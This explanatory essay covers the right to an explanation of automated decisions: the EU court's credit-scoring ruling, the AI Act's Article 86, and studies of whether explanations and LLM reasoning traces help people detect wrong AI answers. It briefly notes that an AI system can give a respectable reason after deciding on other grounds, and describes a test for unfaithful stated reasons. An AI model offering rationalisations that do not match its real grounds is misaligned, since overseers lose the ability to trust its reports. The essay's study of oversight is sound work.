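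The firm gave CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK took the city to another court in Vienna, which noticed that her credit was very good according to the score the firm had disclosed, but the opposite according to the assessment behind the refusal.

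A made-up formula shows why "equal weighting" isn't much help. Suppose that a firm gives marks out of 100 for age, sex and address, and rejects anyone whose average is below 60. Someone with marks of 70, 80 and 15 gets:

(70 + 80 + 15) ÷ 3 = 55.

She could know that the three marks count equally and still have no idea that her address was the problem.

### Why neither a formula nor every step is enough

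The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, the data about her, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. Together, these disclosures amount to a trace of her own assessment, plus many other results for comparison. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

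The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people give their view of a fully automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

Sheh and Monteath (2026) similarly argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that printing a program's memory after every instruction gives information from the real decision process, but that this information is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful except for the most trivial problems.

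Instead, the court required the firm to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. The firm must do this even if the calculation is complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the made-up example, the firm could tell the customer that an address with a mark of 30 would have raised her average to 60 and got her the contract. This is the kind of what-if information that Woodward expects from a good explanation, and it answers part of the behaviour question.

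The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that does not match how the score was calculated. If the firm calculated one score for CK and another for the phone company, it has to explain the score that led to the refusal and why the two scores differ.

An explanation like this might help CK to argue that her address is a poor reason for refusing a phone contract. It wouldn't show whether people with her profile are likely to miss payments of €10 a month. Similarly, the Digitalis Advisor could show a doctor which factor had lowered a dose, but not why that factor should lower it. The firm would also have some choice about which what-ifs to mention because, as Sheh and Monteath point out, infinitely many explanations fit any single decision.

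Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected the rest of its information. The court held that a firm making this claim must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the court ruled that a country can't decide every such case in advance. An official might therefore study the formula while the customer gets a short account of it.

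According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court, not the Court of Justice, has to settle the dispute, and it must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation.

### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

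The request goes to the organisation using the AI system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That is the general starting date in the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and Article 86 isn't among the listed exceptions. But in July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For the listed uses, those rules start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

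The European Commission explained in slides reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The slides describe the proposal, but the final law delays the same sections. Someone in CK's position in December 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR.

The amendment's text on EUR-Lex generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged therefore seems to fall outside Article 86 indefinitely.

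### Explanations that make people agree more

The Court of Justice assumed that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. Researchers have tested the related idea that explanations help people tell good computer advice from bad, and the results have often been disappointing.

In a 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and to answer questions from the entrance test for American law schools. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. In some groups it also explained the advice, for example by highlighting the words that had most influenced its verdict on a review. The advice improved people's results, but the explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was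 correct.

Agreeing more often can still raise someone's score. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 70% of its answers without being able to tell which are right:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% correct.

If an explanation persuades the person to accept 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, the score goes up:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% correct.

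The person is no better at spotting mistakes, and would score 80% by accepting all the advice. If the adviser were right only half the time, the score would be 50% in each case. So if explanations improve accuracy in a study, that doesn't necessarily mean they help people catch errors.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes their five experiments with 731 people, who had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. How often people accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. In a difficult maze, a route drawn on the picture saves a lot of work because people can see whether the line crosses a wall. Checking the same route from a written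 description takes longer.

After reviewing the many conflicting experiments, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a more general theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argued that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A certificate such as 83 × 97 is close to ideal by this standard, but knowing that the word "bitter" counted against a beer doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked it.

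Two other studies fit the theory. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that people made better decisions when the explanation consisted of comparable examples. Scores for how much each part of the input had mattered only made people more likely to accept the AI's advice. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Sources they could check and inconsistencies they could notice helped people tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

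### Reading a language model's reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people judge AI answers they can barely check. They showed high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

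Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other four also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The first column and the accuracy figures in the last column come from the paper. The middle column follows from the other two.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
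|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because people who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as those who saw both sides. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones.

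The two-sided arguments look better for anyone who mainly wants to avoid accepting mistakes. But the difference from the full reasoning, 47% against 55%, is only about eight answers in each group. Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest with two-sided arguments (40.9%) and highest with no explanation (47.3%).

The results fit Fok and Weld's theory fairly well. Nobody could easily verify the answers, and even the best groups did only about 10 points better than guessing. People familiar with a problem seemed to benefit most from R1's reasoning or the summary, perhaps because they could check some of the steps. People who doubted they could solve the problem benefited most from seeing both sides.

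Participants also rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful explanations of how the model had reached its answer, even though these were the only explanations in the study that came from the model's working. This weakens the hope that people can read a chain of thought to understand the model's process.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, looked more directly at whether people can find mistakes. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats:

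- an answer without reasoning;
- an ordinary chain of thought;
- one of several chains of thought, with a score for how many agreed on the answer;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller problems;
- a general template applied to the case.

The researchers started with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 got right in every format, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison. They planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Fifty people judged solutions in the different formats.

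People preferred the formats with an explicit plan or a list of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in an ordinary chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they also more often mistook correct reasoning for an error, and they tended to trust those formats without being very willing to check them. Headings and plans may make an argument easier to read without making any particular step easier to verify. But the experiment used fairly easy problems and deliberately clear errors, so it may overestimate how well people would find a model's real mistakes.

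Ratings of how easy reasoning is to follow are therefore a poor substitute for testing people on reasoning that contains errors. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people gave R1's raw reasoning a median comprehensibility rating of 3.46, compared with 4.56 for algorithm-generated steps known to be correct. Summaries and explanations written afterwards were rated in between. These ratings don't show which text would have helped people notice a wrong answer.

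People may not look for errors if they already agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that agreement with the model's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that people who agreed were less likely to notice the flaws. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. To notice one, a reader has to work out what should have been there, with no false calculation on the page to check.

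Even a careful reader who finds a mistake in the reasoning may be wrong to reject the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in models' reasoning depend on each other and found that most of the mistaken steps played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Reasoning that makes an answer easier to verify has to show which steps the answer depends on, as well as what the steps are.

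These studies are reasonably consistent with Fok and Weld's claim, but the claim should also include Vasconcelos and colleagues' point that people need a reason to make the effort. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI system's recommendation. Deciding first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it.

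### Relying on a track record

If most answers take a lot of work to check, it may be better to ask how often the system has been right. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium for mood disorders for decades without being certain how it works. They had evidence that these drugs worked, whereas many plausible medical theories have turned out to be false. London thought that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant less accuracy.

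The discredited story about bacteria eating glucose is a good example for him, because the rule it helped students to remember still worked.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Some simulations involve far too many steps for anyone to follow. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people can still be justified in believing the results if the process that produces them is usually right. They suggest four kinds of evidence for this:

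- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match real measurements;
- tests of whether the results survive changes to the assumptions;
- the successes and failures of earlier simulations;
- the judgement of experts.

None of these requires reading the trace. Track records also help people judge whether a decision is correct, which many explanations don't. CK might have learned more about whether the refusal was reasonable from the payment records of customers with similar profiles than from the weight the firm gave her address.

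A track record can be precise too. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, an auditor can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the calculation assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the test cases.

The short-list prime program shows what can happen when they don't. It makes no mistakes from 84 to 7,920, but it would misclassify about 12% of hundred-digit numbers. Roughly that share have no factor between 2 and 83, so the program would call them prime, but nearly all of them have larger factors.

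A medical example is more troubling because the test cases looked right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved lives.

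A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have made the pattern look even more reliable. Acting on the predictions would have been dangerous because sending patients with asthma home would have removed the care that made the predictions true.

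A reliabilist can reply that this was the wrong test. London recommended restricting systems to the specific tasks they had been tested on, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who should go home. A trial of the second task might have exposed the problem, though patients could have been harmed before it did. Doctors could spot the problem in advance by reading the rule, but only because they already knew that asthma was dangerous and could check the rule against that knowledge, as Fok and Weld's theory requires.

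Sheh and Monteath warn that an explanation that merely fits a system's observed behaviour may match every test case and still be wrong in others, which can only be found by trying more cases. They advise extreme caution in legal and forensic settings when a system can't give its true reasons, because confidence in it then depends at least partly on statistics.

### Approving an output and understanding its grounds

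Many workplaces use neither method properly. They ask a person to approve the AI system's output and call this human oversight. Lumbroso argues that words in such an arrangement can be used to get somebody to act or to help them understand, and that in the second case the listener should be able to check the words against the facts. An AI system's summary may look like an explanation but serve only to win approval.

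Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval the person would have given regardless of the content. A quick "yes" isn't necessarily a rubber stamp if the reasons are on record and the person has read them. The problem is approval when nobody could find the reasons.

Lumbroso's main example is from Virginia, where judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The risk score behind it was somewhere in the attached worksheets. Judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but they could often follow or ignore the box and still sentence within the guidelines. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2024 that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. The state counted how often judges complied with its guidelines, but it hadn't required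 reasons for following or ignoring the box, so the disparity emerged only in a later statistical study.

Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show requiring reasons would have reduced the gap. A judge or an AI system can write a respectable reason after deciding on other grounds. Lumbroso therefore wants every important decision to come with a condition under which it would have been different, and proposes a way to test that condition.

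Suppose an AI model designing a phone app recommends a login method that uses renewable digital passes. It adds that it would choose another method if a security review required the company to be able to cancel a login immediately. A reader who sees only this record predicts what the model would recommend under that requirement. A tester then gives the same model the task again without showing it the record, once unchanged, once with the new requirement, and once with an irrelevant change, such as a new colour scheme for the app. If the new requirement doesn't change the recommendation, or the new colour scheme does, the stated reasons need investigating.

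This is similar to the hint experiments, which also changed one thing and watched the answer. Its practical advantage is that a company can run a model again, which it can't do with a judge. In CK's case, a data protection official could have changed her address in the credit assessment to see whether the result changed as the firm had claimed.

Lumbroso hasn't yet shown that the test improves oversight. Most of the paper's examples come from Lumbroso's own projects and serve as illustrations, and Lumbroso doesn't establish how often approval would occur without successful prediction, or the reverse. A failed prediction could also have several causes, including an unstable model or missing background information.

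Passing the test doesn't make a decision correct either. The short-list program's reason for calling 7,921 prime is faithful but unsound, and it would let a second reader predict the program's verdict on any number above 83, including the numbers the program gets wrong.
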